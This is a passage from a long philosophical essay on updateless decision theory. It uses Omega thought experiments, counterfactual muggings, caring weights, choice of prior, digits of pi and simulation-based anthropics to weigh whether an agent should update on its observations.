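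A system that reasons causally sees no point in becoming one that refuses to pay, because the researcher is predicting from its old code and nothing it does now can change that prediction. So it stays as it is, the researcher predicts that it will pay, and it loses $100 million. A system that treats its decision as the output of the algorithm in the old code refuses, and the researcher leaves it alone. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modification by a causal reasoner only fixes problems that begin after the modification. The 2010 test, whether you ever had a reason to commit, can therefore give bad results if a causal theorist applies it.

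The blackmail story supports the left-hand column of the table but has much less bearing on the top row. The system that refuses blackmail is better off in the actual world, whereas in the mugging and the star case only another possible self benefits. *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests that these two types of problem may need different mechanisms, so success with blackmail is weak evidence for (B).

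One possible justification for using the prior comes from *Coherent care*, a recent essay on updateless choice, which suggests judging a decision procedure by its average performance. You put the procedure into a problem that can query what it would do in various situations, including some that never arise, and see how well things turn out on average. By this standard, (B) is far better. The essay rejects the compromise on which (B) is the best policy and (A) is the best act, partly because an agent's decisions should work together instead of undermining one another. But it concedes that somebody has to supply the prior, and that an agent may reasonably turn down the mugging if it wants its utility in the real world.

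*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) offers another justification, based on what you are: "You're all your copies at once." On this view, your decision in the mugging affects both the heads world and the tails world, and learning which one you are in changes nothing. But on its own, having copies in both worlds supports only the left-hand column. You could agree that your choice settles what happens in the tails world and still dismiss that world because you know the coin landed heads.

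You might also choose (B) because you care about the tails world. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* notes that this reason, unlike one based on commitment, can apply to facts you have always known. It works for Omega's coin but is much harder to apply to a digit of pi, since you would have to care about a mathematically impossible world.

The l-zombie argument goes further than any of these, because it is meant to derive both things (B) requires from one premise, that you are a decision procedure. If so, your answer is the same in both worlds, which links your choice to Omega's prediction. The procedure also exists in both worlds, so it never had any evidence of heads and was never entitled to drop the prior.

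### What a defender of (A) would deny

A defender of (A) can reject that premise. You have a decision procedure, but you are also a particular physical person, and that person does have evidence. Fallenstein accepts this much by allowing you to believe that the coin landed heads. A defender of (B) then has to explain why you should choose using only the information available to the procedure when you have more.

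The defence of "I think, therefore I exist" is also open to doubt. Fallenstein accepts the rule because following it does no harm across all the minds that would follow it, real or not. But this test already judges a rule of reasoning from outside any particular world, much as an updateless agent judges a policy. Someone who thinks that seeing an ordinary star is enough on its own to justify believing in heads won't agree that the belief stops being justified when it harms an imaginary person. To such a reader, Fallenstein is assuming much of what the argument was meant to prove.

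Several of Fallenstein's readers rejected the idea that an l-zombie can choose, since a program that nobody runs doesn't return anything. How much this objection matters depends on what Omega has to do to predict you.

The link between your choice and a prediction made a million years ago is also disputed. Causal decision theorists deny that it should count, and those who think it should haven't agreed on how to define it. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what would happen if an algorithm returned a different answer from the one it does. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations*, Dai suggested that we may not need such an account, because it might be enough to ask what is likely to be true given that the algorithm returns a certain answer.

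Finally, you could accept everything about the shared procedure and still choose (A). Suppose you agree that by choosing (B) you make it true that humanity would have flourished under a purple star. You also know that there is no purple star and that everyone you have ever met will die. The calculation counts a survivor in the tails world as fully as a survivor in this one and weights each world by its prior probability. Sharing a decision procedure with someone in the tails world doesn't force you to value the two worlds that way.

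## The view that it depends on which worlds the agent cares about

Defenders of (A) and (B) can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much the people under the purple star matter. On a third view, this is their only disagreement, and no rule of rationality can settle it, because rationality doesn't determine what you should care about.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of this view in a comment on Fallenstein's 2014 post. Fallenstein had half-jokingly written of a "magical reality fluid" that conscious people have and l-zombies lack. Christiano said he would be mildly surprised if anything of the kind had metaphysical significance, since people in a universe without it would have all the evidence for it that we have. He suspected that what "really exists" depends at least partly on preferences, so that calling a world real is roughly saying that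 you care what happens in it.

Christiano then said that if you don't care what happens in worlds where you don't exist, you and your counterpart in the mugging want different things, and you can bargain as people with different interests usually do. If you do care about those worlds, he couldn't see why it should matter to your choice whether you physically exist.

### Bargaining with a counterpart

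Bargaining works when each side has something to offer. In a symmetrical mugging, Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Two counterparts who care only about their own worlds each gain $9,900 if both pay, and nothing if neither does. Each would gain more by refusing while the other paid, but they reason alike, so neither can expect that to happen.

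The ordinary mugging has no such exchange, since you give up $100 and your counterpart has nothing to give back. The star case is even less promising, because it isn't clear that you have a counterpart. In the ordinary case, if the coin had landed tails, there would at least have been a version of you who remembers your whole life up to the toss and very much hopes that you would say (B). Under a purple star, history would have had a million years to go differently, and Fallenstein assumed that you wouldn't have existed there as a conscious being, so the other party would be strangers.

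You can't compromise by choosing at random either, because on tails Omega destroys humanity if it can't predict you. So an agent that cares only about worlds it lives in will choose (A), unless it made a deal before it could tell which world it was in, which nobody in the star case had the chance to do.

### How much concern is enough

Caring can come in degrees. In a comment of March 2014, Dai asked Fallenstein about an agent that cares somewhat less, but still cares, about worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer. He changed the sums in the mugging so that you pay $100 in one world to gain $101 in the other. A fully updateless agent still pays, because paying is worth 50 cents on average before the toss, but an agent that cares a little less about the other world doesn't.

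To see where the line falls, let the caring weight *w* be how much you value what happens in a world you know isn't your own, relative to your own world. At *w* = 1 you value them equally, and at *w* = 0 the other world counts for nothing. Multiply the prior of the other world by *w* and leave your own world's prior as it is. Counting survival as 1 and destruction as 0, in the star case

(A) is worth 1/1000,

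(B) is worth *w* × 999/1000,

so (B) is better when *w* is above 1/999, or about 0.001. In the original mugging, paying is better when

½ × *w* × $10,000 > ½ × $100,

which means *w* above 0.01. With Dai's sums it has to be above 100/101, or about 0.99.

| Problem | What you give up in your world | What the other world gains | Prior odds, other world to yours | (B), or paying, is better when *w* exceeds |
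|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star case | Humanity's survival | Humanity's survival | 999 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Mugging, original sums | $100 | $10,000 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 |
| Mugging, Dai's sums | $100 | $101 | 1 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Star case with a fair coin | Humanity's survival | Humanity's survival | 1 to 1 | 1 |

You could care a hundred times less about the people under the purple star than about the people around you and still have good reason to choose (B), but only because the coin is lopsided. With a fair coin, anyone who favours their own world even slightly should choose (A). The weight you must give the people under the purple star, relative to those around you, to justify (B) stays low even if Omega is less accurate. It is about 0.00125 if Omega's prediction on tails is right 90% of the time, and about 0.05 if it is right 51% of the time.

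Updating gives the same choices as setting *w* to 0. Only your own world then counts, and its prior of 1/1000 shrinks the value of both options equally, so it can't change their order. Setting *w* to 1 gives updateless choice. In the star case, then, one rule can produce both answers when people with different values apply it. (Fallenstein later tested total indifference to worlds without oneself as a formal rule, and rejected it.)

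Defended this way, (B) also avoids one of DiGiovanni's objections. DiGiovanni says that calling an updateless policy the best one begs the question, because it is best only from a perspective that is unsure of something you now know. Someone who chooses (B) because they care about the tails world doesn't need that perspective, since they choose it knowing how the coin fell.

### Selfish and impartial values

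If the answer depends on caring weights, it would help to know where a weight below 1 comes from. Dai took up a closely related puzzle in *Where do selfish values come from?*, and his 2014 comment gave that discussion as his reason for doubting that anyone should be fully updateless. People seem to care more about themselves than about others, yet nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. Dai saw three ways to build a selfish agent:

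- It values only what it perceives.
- It values what happens in the world, and its fixed goals contain a detailed description of itself from the moment of its creation.
- It begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

An agent with a built-in description of itself can be stable, but people aren't built that way. Agents of the other two designs refuse to pay in the mugging, and would want to change themselves if they expected it. An example from the discussion under the post shows why. Someone is about to copy you, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, you want the chooser to give the other copy two units, since both copies are equally your future. Afterwards, if the chooser values only its own perceptions, it takes the one unit for itself.

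In the star case, an agent whose concern narrows as it observes things favours (B) before it sees Alpha Centauri, because it still cares about people under either kind of star. Once it sees an ordinary star, it stops caring about anyone who sees a purple one and favours (A), so an outsider couldn't tell it apart from an agent that had updated.

Dai thought that an AI of this design would freeze its values. A human might instead decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and try to rewind it. Someone who freezes their values after seeing the ordinary star chooses (A), and someone who rewinds them to before they saw it chooses (B). If you rewind to before your first observation, you are no longer selfish. Dai didn't know which to recommend, and he left open the possibility that we might keep our "irrational" way of deciding because we would rather not become too alien.

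Some of his readers found selfishness less mysterious. One pointed out that you are connected only to your own nervous system, so you feel only your own pains. Another thought that a goal can refer to "whoever has this goal" without describing that person, much as the same memory address can hold different data on different computers. The same reader noted that caring about a particular individual can include caring about what would have happened to them in other circumstances.

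This last kind of selfishness distinguishes the plain case from the star case, which neither the commitment argument's critics nor the l-zombie argument could do. Suppose you care only about yourself and your family, but care about all of you equally in every possible world. In the plain case, the tails world contains the same family up to the toss, and (B) gives them a 999 in 1,000 chance. In the star case, the tails world almost certainly contains none of you, so (B) sacrifices your family without helping anyone you care about. You should then choose (B) in the plain case and (A) in the star case, whether or not you had a chance to commit.

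Few people are quite that narrow. Dai also suggested that a person's values might have two parts, an other-regarding part that stays updateless and a self-regarding part that changes with what they observe. Let *H* be the value you put on humanity's survival, judged by the prior, and *S* the value you put on your own, judged by what you now know. Then

(A) is worth 1/1000 × *H* + *S*,

(B) is worth 999/1000 × *H*,

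and (B) is better if *H* is more than about 1.002 times *S*. So anyone who cares noticeably more about humanity than about their own life should choose (B). The same person would refuse to pay in the mugging if the money is only for themselves, which seems closer to how many people actually feel than either full updating or none.

### The Great Filter

The star case comes from an argument about whether a certain kind of news is good or bad, and people's answers there also depended on whose lives they counted. To explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that almost nothing gets past some obstacle between dead matter and a civilization that spreads across the galaxy. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. We have been lucky if it is behind us (the origin of life, say), but if it is still ahead, we probably won't get past it. The philosopher Nick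 Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless, since fossils there would suggest that the early steps are easy and the hard one is yet to come.

Dai disagreed in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*. He offered two scenarios to show that, given the choice, we should want the filter to come late.

In the first, Omega will toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. It will toss the coin either in one minute or in five years, depending on which it predicts you would choose one day before the five years are up. You now want your later self to choose the late toss, because with probability ½ that gives everyone five more years. Your later self will already have had those years and might prefer the early toss, because if Omega had tossed early, being alive would mean the danger had passed. Dai held that your later self should still choose the late toss, since choosing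 the early one would be inconsistent with what you want now.

Fallenstein adapted the second scenario into the puzzle about the digit of pi. In this scenario too, Omega predicted a million years ago whether you would press a button, but it also tossed a fair coin, and humanity is in danger only if the coin landed heads.

| | Coin landed tails | Coin landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| You press | Nothing happens | Humanity perishes now |
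| You don't press | Nothing happens | Humanity perished a million years ago |

Pressing again gives humanity an extra million years, so Dai concluded that you should press if you think human history so far has been worth having. This is hard to accept when your hand is over the button. You are alive, so if you don't press, the coin must have landed tails and everyone is safe, whereas pressing seems to carry an even chance of killing everybody.

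Dai thought the same feeling explains the gloom about fossils on Mars. We imagine ourselves living through the disaster and forget that an early filter would have meant no human beings. If we would choose a late filter over an early one, he argued, it makes no sense to call it bad news that the filter is late.

One commenter agreed that late filters are better from a God's-eye view but still found the news discouraging, because they were "stuck in ordinary decision theory, with less than universal values". They wanted information that would help them make choices now for themselves and their descendants, and it didn't seem very relevant to them what they might have wanted to commit to before the universe began. Another reader replied that it is correct to look at things as if from before the beginning of time "no matter what your values are".

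"Less than universal values" can mean caring about only some people or caring about only some possible worlds, and the answer is right only about the second. If you care only about yourself and your descendants, but care about them in every possible world, you should press, because on heads pressing gives you a life up to today and not pressing means you were never born. To refuse, you have to be indifferent to what would have happened to you in worlds you have already ruled out. That attitude is stranger than ordinary selfishness, though perhaps common.

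News can also be bad for you while describing something good for people in general. A third reader imagined a disease that 99% of people have and that kills them by the age of 20. You are 25 and think you are safe. Then a scientist discovers that it can kill people as late as 30. Most people may get ten more years than expected, but you have good reason to be upset. Dai admitted that he didn't really know why we sort news into good and bad, and so might be wrong about the late filter. He still thought that ordinary decision theory had obvious flaws.

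### Choosing (B) and being sad about it

In 2014 Fallenstein came to agree with Dai about what to choose but not about how to feel. On this view, you should prefer the late filter but not be happy to learn that the filter is late. Likewise, you should choose (B) under an ordinary star and be sad about it.

This view separates acting from believing. Fallenstein thought that updateless reasoning always gives the right action, so "I think, therefore I am" would play no fundamental role in a well-designed AI. Fallenstein still wanted to keep the belief that the coin landed heads, simply because of a wish to know what the physical world is like.

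Can you sincerely prefer (B) and be miserable about choosing it? When Dai's readers argued about the late filter, one said that "Emotions aren't preferences", and another replied that there is something wrong with a person who is unhappy to learn that the world has moved towards what they prefer. The reader who told Fallenstein that a good moral choice should make you happy also wanted feelings to match preferences.

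In the star case they can match. Someone who chooses (B) prefers humanity to survive, and in this world it won't. They can be sure both that choosing (B) was an excellent bet and that losing it is terrible news. The 2010 discussion included the opposite case, in which a man wakes to find that he got drunk, bought a lottery ticket and won. Buying the ticket was a poor decision, but learning that he won is still good news.

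Sadness is harder to explain for someone who fully accepts Christiano's suggestion and gives both worlds a weight of 1. To them, "the coin landed heads" only specifies which of two equally real worlds they are in. Dai reasoned similarly that winning the lottery is good news only if you stop caring about the versions of you that lost. Fallenstein's advice makes more sense if this world exists in some way that the purple-starred one doesn't, but the view that reality is a matter of preference was supposed to avoid that assumption.

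### Is the question settled or only moved?

Christiano later told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he thought the disagreement over updatelessness was largely semantic. People differ over which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right". That may well be true of two philosophers who would build the same AI, but it can't fully explain a disagreement in the star case, where one of them saves everyone and the other kills everyone.

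The caring weight does remove the accusation of bad reasoning, since you can't show that someone with *w* = 0 or *w* = 1 has made a mistake about the coin. But the weight doesn't explain either choice by itself. If the only evidence that you care about the tails world is that you choose (B), then we learn nothing new from being told that you choose (B) because you care. We need independent evidence of what you care about.

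One proposed test is whether you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to stop your loved ones from dying in a hypothetical situation. If the situation depends on a very distant digit of pi, you would pay for the case where the digit is even and also for the case where it is odd, although you know that one of them is impossible. This shows that you can care about an impossible world while you don't know which world is impossible. The question in the star case is whether you should still care once you do know, and here most people would probably keep the penny.

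It also isn't obvious that you may set the weight wherever you like. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* was willing to say that updating is correct for people with indexical values, those that refer to "me", "here" or "now", but that leaves open whether such values are correct. If they are, the commenter found it odd that so few would hold them, because agents that can change themselves would mostly have stopped updating long ago, and people like us would do only a tiny fraction of all the thinking in the universe.

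Some defenders of the caring view go further and treat all probabilities as amounts of concern. They care more about worlds with simple laws, and say that their decisions are the same as if they thought those worlds more likely to exist. Fallenstein replied to this idea in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014). In a comment there, Dai found it just as plausible that we have, or ought to have, some other pattern of concern. He guessed that to make progress, we would first need to better understand what it means for creatures like us, who have no built-in utility function, to have one set of values rather than another.

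The question is now whether you should care about people you know will never exist, rather than whether to use the prior or the updated probabilities. This is an improvement, because people can think about it without any decision theory. A defender of (B) can say that the people under the purple star would have loved their children as much as we love ours, and that they lose their claim on you only because of how a coin fell. A defender of (A) can answer that those people don't exist, so no children will die under a purple star whatever you choose, whereas everyone's children here will die if you choose (B).

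If the defender of (A) is right, the tails world has zero weight, which is below even the low threshold of 1/999 that (B) needs. Doubt about this isn't enough to justify (B). Suppose you give a 1% chance to the view that both worlds matter equally, and a 99% chance to the view that the tails world doesn't matter. The tails world's average weight is then 0.01, about ten times what (B) needs. But acting on that average treats doubt about morality like doubt about the weather, and it would have you kill everyone alive because of a theory you are 99% sure is false.

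The threshold also depends on the old odds. Someone who cares about the tails world could refuse to multiply that concern by 999, on the ground that the coin has landed and the odds no longer apply. They would then compare one humanity with another and choose (A) if they preferred their own even slightly. A small amount of concern leads to (B) only if you weight it by a probability that no human being ever held.

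## Which prior the choice should be judged by

The case for (B) relies on a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity, but that figure is only right from the standpoint of the moment just before Omega tossed the coin. Simple Updateless Decision Theory and the stability theorems that Demski and colleagues proved in 2025 both take the prior as given, and neither explains where it should come from. Without such an explanation, "choose what is best by the prior" could mean either (A) or (B).

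### Three starting points

Suppose your choice settles what Omega predicted, and you judge the star case from each of three standpoints.

| Standpoint | Probability of heads | Humanity's chance with (A) | Humanity's chance with (B) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the toss, knowing Omega's rules | 1/1000 | 1/1000 | 999/1000 | (B) |
| Your birth, if you already knew the star's colour and what it meant | 1 | 1 | 0 | (A) |
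| Yesterday, knowing the star's colour but not what it meant | *r* | *r* | 1 − *r* | (B) if *r* is below ½ |

In the last row, you know that Alpha Centauri looks ordinary, but not how its colour relates to the coin. Let *r* be the probability that an ordinary star goes with the heads world, in which Omega asks you to choose. If it does, (A) saves humanity. If it goes with the tails world, Omega never asks you anything and saves humanity only if it predicted that you would choose (B). So (B) is better when *r* is below one half.

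How large is *r*? Suppose you know the coin's bias, and you know that Omega used a purple star to mark one of the two results, but not which. Let *c* be the chance that purple marked tails. An ordinary star can then come about in two ways. Either the coin landed heads and purple marked tails, which has probability 1/1000 × *c*, or the coin landed tails and purple marked heads, which has probability 999/1000 × (1 − *c*). Therefore

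*r* = *c* ÷ (*c* + 999 × (1 − *c*)).

| Chance that purple marked tails (*c*) | Humanity's chance with (A), which is *r* | Humanity's chance with (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

If you have no idea which result purple marked, the star's colour tells you nothing about how the coin fell, so the odds are the same as before the toss. You would have to be more than 99.9% sure that purple marked tails before (A) became better. The threshold is this high only because the coin is so lopsided. With a fair coin, *r* equals *c*, and even a slight hunch about Omega's habits would decide the choice.

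This is a problem for the 2010 argument, because its claim that you never had a reason to commit to (B) assumes you already knew the rules of the game, including what a purple star would mean. In the story, nobody knows that until Omega explains it. A defender of (A) can object that nobody ever held odds of 999 to 1, but the same objection applies to being certain of heads before Omega spoke. Only the third of the three standpoints resembles one that real people have held, and from that standpoint (B) is usually the better choice.

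The third standpoint also changes who could benefit from (B). Under a purple star, the people (B) saves are strangers whose history has differed from yours for a million years. But yesterday, for all you knew, tails went with an ordinary star and you were living in the tails world. Someone who cares only about their own family would then have had as much reason to favour (B) as someone who cares about everybody.

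All this assumes that on tails, Omega has not yet acted on its prediction. If it would have destroyed humanity a million years ago, you already know that it didn't, and the fact that you are alive is also evidence.

### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

One of Fallenstein's readers made the point about unknown connections in reply to the mugging with the green sky, and credited it to Lauro Langosco. The reader supposed that you had committed in advance about logical facts as well as ordinary ones. You know that the sky is blue, but not what follows from it. When Omega explains how the sky, your choice and your payoff are linked, you don't update on the explanation, so having seen a blue sky all your life makes no difference.

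The reader nevertheless concluded that you shouldn't pay. On this view, refusing changes the situation in which Omega will make its demand, and so what a blue sky indicates, but it doesn't change humanity's chances.

That conclusion depends on an assumption about the game. If humanity survives with some fixed probability whatever Omega predicts, and the only thing your policy changes is when Omega makes its demand, then payers and refusers have the same chance of a good future, and payers are poorer. Fallenstein had described such a game in the same discussion, and the reader may have had it in mind.

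Omega's coin is different, because on tails humanity's survival depends on the prediction. The ordinary mugging is different too. If a blue sky goes with the side on which you pay with probability *r*, then being a payer is worth

−$100 × *r* + $10,000 × (1 − *r*),

which is positive whenever *r* is below 100/101, or about 0.99. So you can accept everything the reader says about the colour of the sky and still pay.

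Omega's explanation also probably doesn't count as a logical fact, because it is news from Omega about what Omega would have done. If you update on it, *r* becomes 1 and (A) is better again. The third standpoint therefore supports (B) only if you ignore what Omega has just said about the star. Ignoring something you learned ten minutes ago is much easier to accept than ignoring something you have known all your life, but it is still a refusal to update.

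### How far back to go

If you may ignore what you learned in the last ten minutes, why not what you learned in the last ten years? Even people who are willing to pay in the mugging worry about this. As a child you knew very little and may have belonged to a religion you now reject, so you probably don't want to honour every commitment you would have made then. You could imagine a much wiser child instead, but then you have to decide what she knows, and she can't know how the coin fell. If you imagine yourself before birth, you even have to decide whether you would know any arithmetic.

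You want to choose from a standpoint where you know that Omega plays this game but not how the coin landed, and there may never have been a time when anyone was in that position. Even if you could settle on a standpoint, you might have no idea which option is best from it. Once you are willing to choose an option you know is worse for everyone around you, you have lost the usual safeguard against foolish commitments.

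Judging the choice by an earlier prior does not always change the answer. Suppose you go back to before Omega picked its coin, when it could just as easily have picked one that favoured heads. You should still choose (B) on hearing that the coin favoured tails, because Omega's prediction is about what you would do after hearing that.

Going back to before you knew which predictor exists is much riskier. Imagine a mirror predictor, which saves humanity only if it predicts that you would choose (A) on hearing Omega's speech. It never meets you and never makes the speech. Let it be *k* times as probable as Omega. Leaving out the common factor of Omega's own probability,

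(A) is worth 1/1000 + *k*,

(B) is worth 999/1000,

so (A) is better when *k* is above 0.998. Someone who has met Omega will naturally say that Omega is the one that exists. But someone who refuses to update on anything they have observed can't say this, and has to fall back on how probable each predictor seemed before they had seen anything at all.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* describes a similar difficulty for muggings that depend on a mathematical fact. You want to be updateless enough to give Omega the money, but not so updateless that you fail to understand the problem and do something random.

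### When the coin is a digit of pi

Fallenstein's first version used a distant digit of pi, which has always had the same value. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a problem of this kind that Dai posed. The "coin" is whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. You can't calculate the digit today, but you will be able to by the time Omega asks for money, and you have to decide now what your later self will do.

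To see what you should settle on, suppose an AI has to decide whether a program it writes to face the mugging will pay, and the AI bears the program's gains and losses. Writing "pay" is accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds, the bet is worth $4,950, as in the original mugging, so the AI writes "pay". The program later calculates that the digit is even and pays the $100 anyway, even though the world that would benefit, where the digit is odd, is as impossible as one in which 2 + 2 = 5.

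A commenter objected that this game has no clear rules. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done if it had been even and you had checked it. But if you had checked it correctly, you would have found that it was odd.

You could even profit from the confusion by adopting the rule "pay only if I calculate that the digit is odd". If the digit is odd, and Omega predicts you by letting a copy of you do the calculation, the copy pays and you win $10,000. If the digit is even, you calculate that it is even and keep your $100. To prevent this, Omega would have to consider a version of you that finds an even digit, and somebody would have to explain what that version is like.

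If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, you pay" and "if the digit is even, you don't pay" are both true, because anything follows from a falsehood. One suggestion is that Omega could go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. For a program that simply pays when asked, the first statement has a very short proof, while proving the second might require calculating a million digits.

Dependence on proof length may be fair even to an agent whose digit happens to be easy to calculate. Perhaps a mathematical fact can stand in for a coin toss only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. An agent would have worked out that 1 = 1, for example, before it could commit to anything. This would explain why hardly anyone would sacrifice humanity over the first digit of pi, even if they were somewhat tempted to over a distant one.

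Another answer, in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, depends on how Omega chose its question. If Omega asks whether a certain digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and you can verify that it chose those numbers independently of the digit, then on this view you should give "yes" a probability of 0.3, even if you could easily work out the digit. The commenter would keep paying in a fair game of this kind even when the result was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

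The same commenter suggested that Omega could toss a real coin to decide whether to check for an odd digit or an even one. This makes paying much easier to defend, because you only need to care about a world in which Omega's coin fell the other way, not one in which pi is different. The star case already has a real coin, and Omega never lies about it, so a defender of (B) there doesn't need to appeal to impossible worlds.

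### Getting stuck with a bad prior

Martín Soto argued in February 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve most problems. When you fix a prior and follow it permanently, you are betting that your beliefs were sound when you fixed it. You can then coordinate with versions of yourself in other possible worlds, but you may lose the benefit of what you learn later, and you can't tell in advance which discoveries you will want to act on.

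Soto's main example is the game of Chicken. Two players each choose whether to be aggressive or give way, and both do worst if neither gives way. A player who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a conflict, but the other can exploit this by committing to aggression first. So each has a reason to commit early, before learning anything that might make them back down. If both start out confident that the other will give way, both commit and end up in conflict.

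One commenter replied that an updateless agent can still learn, where learning means reacting to new information the way your past self would want you to. Your past self can want you to act differently depending on what you see, so you never need to stay ignorant. Soto agreed but said the problem remains, because your prior determines which actions should depend on which information, and agents with different priors will reach different answers.

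Both points apply to the star case. Suppose Omega shows you good evidence that the coin favoured heads. Your past self would want you to choose (A) after seeing that evidence, so an updateless agent can correct a mistake about the bias. But suppose the agent started with a prior on which the mirror predictor was more probable than Omega, and the mirror predictor acts on what the agent would do after a lifetime of evidence for Omega. The agent will then choose (A) however much of that evidence it sees. The reply to Soto is right about any discovery that your past self weighed sensibly, but it doesn't help if your past self's weights were wrong.

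You could try to avoid this by letting the prior change slowly. One proposal has a slow learner choose policies and a fast learner carry them out. The slow learner keeps the fast one from abandoning a good policy as soon as the coin lands, but can eventually change the policy itself. In the star case, your slow learner learned the colour of Alpha Centauri decades ago but has had only ten minutes to learn what it means, so it might recommend (B) today and (A) if Omega gave you a few years to think about it. You would still have to decide how slow the slow learner should be.

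### Is there a principled place to stop?

The table compares four standpoints that could give (B).

| Judge the choice from | When it gives (B) in the star case | What a defender of (B) might dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the toss, knowing Omega's rules | Always | Nobody has ever been in that position |
| Yesterday, before Omega explained the star | If you were less than 99.9% sure that purple marked tails | It gives (A) to anyone who grew up knowing what the star meant |
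| Before you observed or calculated anything | If *k* is below 0.998 | It could have you destroy humanity for a world in which pi starts with an even digit |
| Before you observed anything, but keeping what you can calculate | If *k* is below 0.998 | It treats a digit you calculate differently from one you learn by looking at a star |

Judging from yesterday has the advantage that people really were in that position. But it can't support everything Fallenstein argued for in 2014. If a lifetime of memories is only a longer input to your decision procedure, someone who learned as a child what a purple star would mean should also choose (B).

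If you judge the choice from just before the toss, everyone should choose (B). But this requires you to forget how the coin fell while remembering Omega's rules, and Fallenstein's argument doesn't justify that combination. It was that your decision procedure would give the same answer to the same input in either world, so the input is no evidence about the coin. But Omega's account of the rules is part of that input, so by the same reasoning it is no evidence that the rules are real or that Omega exists.

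In the last row, you set aside everything you have observed but keep your mathematics. The two are treated differently because, as a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explained, you usually learn from an observation which of several possible worlds you are in, whereas you can learn from a calculation about the possible worlds themselves. You can go on caring about a world you turned out not to be in, unless a calculation shows that it was never possible and so has nobody in it to care about.

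The commenter conceded that the line isn't sharp. Another commenter imagined a fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact and not knowing the answer would feel exactly alike. In Fallenstein's pi scenario, an AI that learned the digit from Alpha Centauri would press the button, but one that calculated the same digit would not. An AI that hadn't yet done either might even prefer not to calculate it.

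Still, this is the best of the four. Under it, someone who has always known what the star meant should choose (B), and no one has to sacrifice humanity over the first digit of pi. Some defenders of (B) will reject it because they would pay in a mugging even after calculating the digit, but others are content to update on their own calculations.

It requires you to think, before counting any observation as evidence, that the mirror predictor is less likely than Omega. That seems reasonable, because basing humanity's survival on how you would respond to a speech about somebody else's rules is even stranger than what Omega does. But if you choose (B) on this basis, you are staking everyone's life on a guess about which imaginary beings are more likely, without checking that guess against anything you have ever seen.

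## Whether the agent can be sure it is not the prediction

The case for (A) relies on the ordinary star being proof that the coin landed heads. Whether it is proof depends on how Omega predicts people, which the story doesn't explain.

Suppose Omega predicts you by running a complete simulation of you. It wants to know what you would choose under an ordinary star after hearing that the coin landed heads, so the simulation has to see an ordinary star and hear that announcement, even if the real Alpha Centauri is purple. If the simulation is conscious, somebody in the tails world has exactly the experiences you are having now, including memories of a lifetime under an ordinary star.

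### If Omega simulates you

The statistician Radford Neal raised this possibility for Newcomb's problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). To predict a difficult choice accurately, a predictor would have to measure your brain in detail and simulate it on a very powerful computer. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious, and you can't know that you aren't it.

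This can change what a causal decision theorist does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider someone who thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If they are the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1 million in it. If they are real, it costs them $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

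0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same reasoning works in the star case. Suppose Omega runs one simulation before the toss, so there is one simulated you whichever way the coin lands, and on heads there is also a real you. The probability that you are a particular one of these is the prior of its world divided by the sum of the priors for all of them, 1.001.

| Who you might be | Prior of that world | Probability that this is you | What your choice does |
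|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation, in the tails world | 0.999 | 0.999 ÷ 1.001, or about 0.998 | (B) saves humanity, (A) destroys it |
| The simulation, in the heads world | 0.001 | About 0.001 | Nothing |
| The real person, in the heads world | 0.001 | About 0.001 | (A) saves humanity, (B) destroys it |

You can update on everything you see, count only what your choice causes, and still find that (B) is 999 times as likely as (A) to save humanity. One reader of *SUDT* similarly thought that, because heads was so unlikely in the plain case, perhaps the coin hadn't landed heads and the reader was inside one of Omega's simulations, and so should choose (B) for the good of the world outside. If Omega predicts choices by simulating people, those who update and those who don't will make the same choice.

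This assumes that you would care about the world outside even if you were the simulation. Neal similarly assumed that the simulated you sympathizes with the real one or had planned to give the money to charity. Most people would presumably care whether humanity survived. But someone who cares only about their own family should still choose (A). If they are the simulation in the tails world, their family exists at most inside the simulation, and neither answer helps their family. If they are real, (A) saves their family.

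### How many of you there are

Whether each instance of you should get the full weight of its world is also disputed in the Sleeping Beauty problem. There, a coin decides whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking, and we ask how likely she should think each result is when she wakes. "Thirders" give each waking the full weight of its world, as the table does with instances. "Halfers" instead divide each world's prior probability among the instances in it. In the star case, halfers give 0.999 to being the simulation in the tails world and 0.0005 to each of the other two possibilities, so they also choose (B).

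The method of counting matters more when the coin is fair. Thirders then give each possibility a probability of 1/3, so (A) and (B) are equally good, as they are if you judge before the toss. Halfers give 1/2 to being the simulation on tails and only 1/4 to being real, so a causal decision theorist who counts like a halfer prefers (B) for no good reason. Cooper and colleagues build on an earlier proof that a causal decision theorist who counts like a thirder can always adopt the policy that is best in advance.

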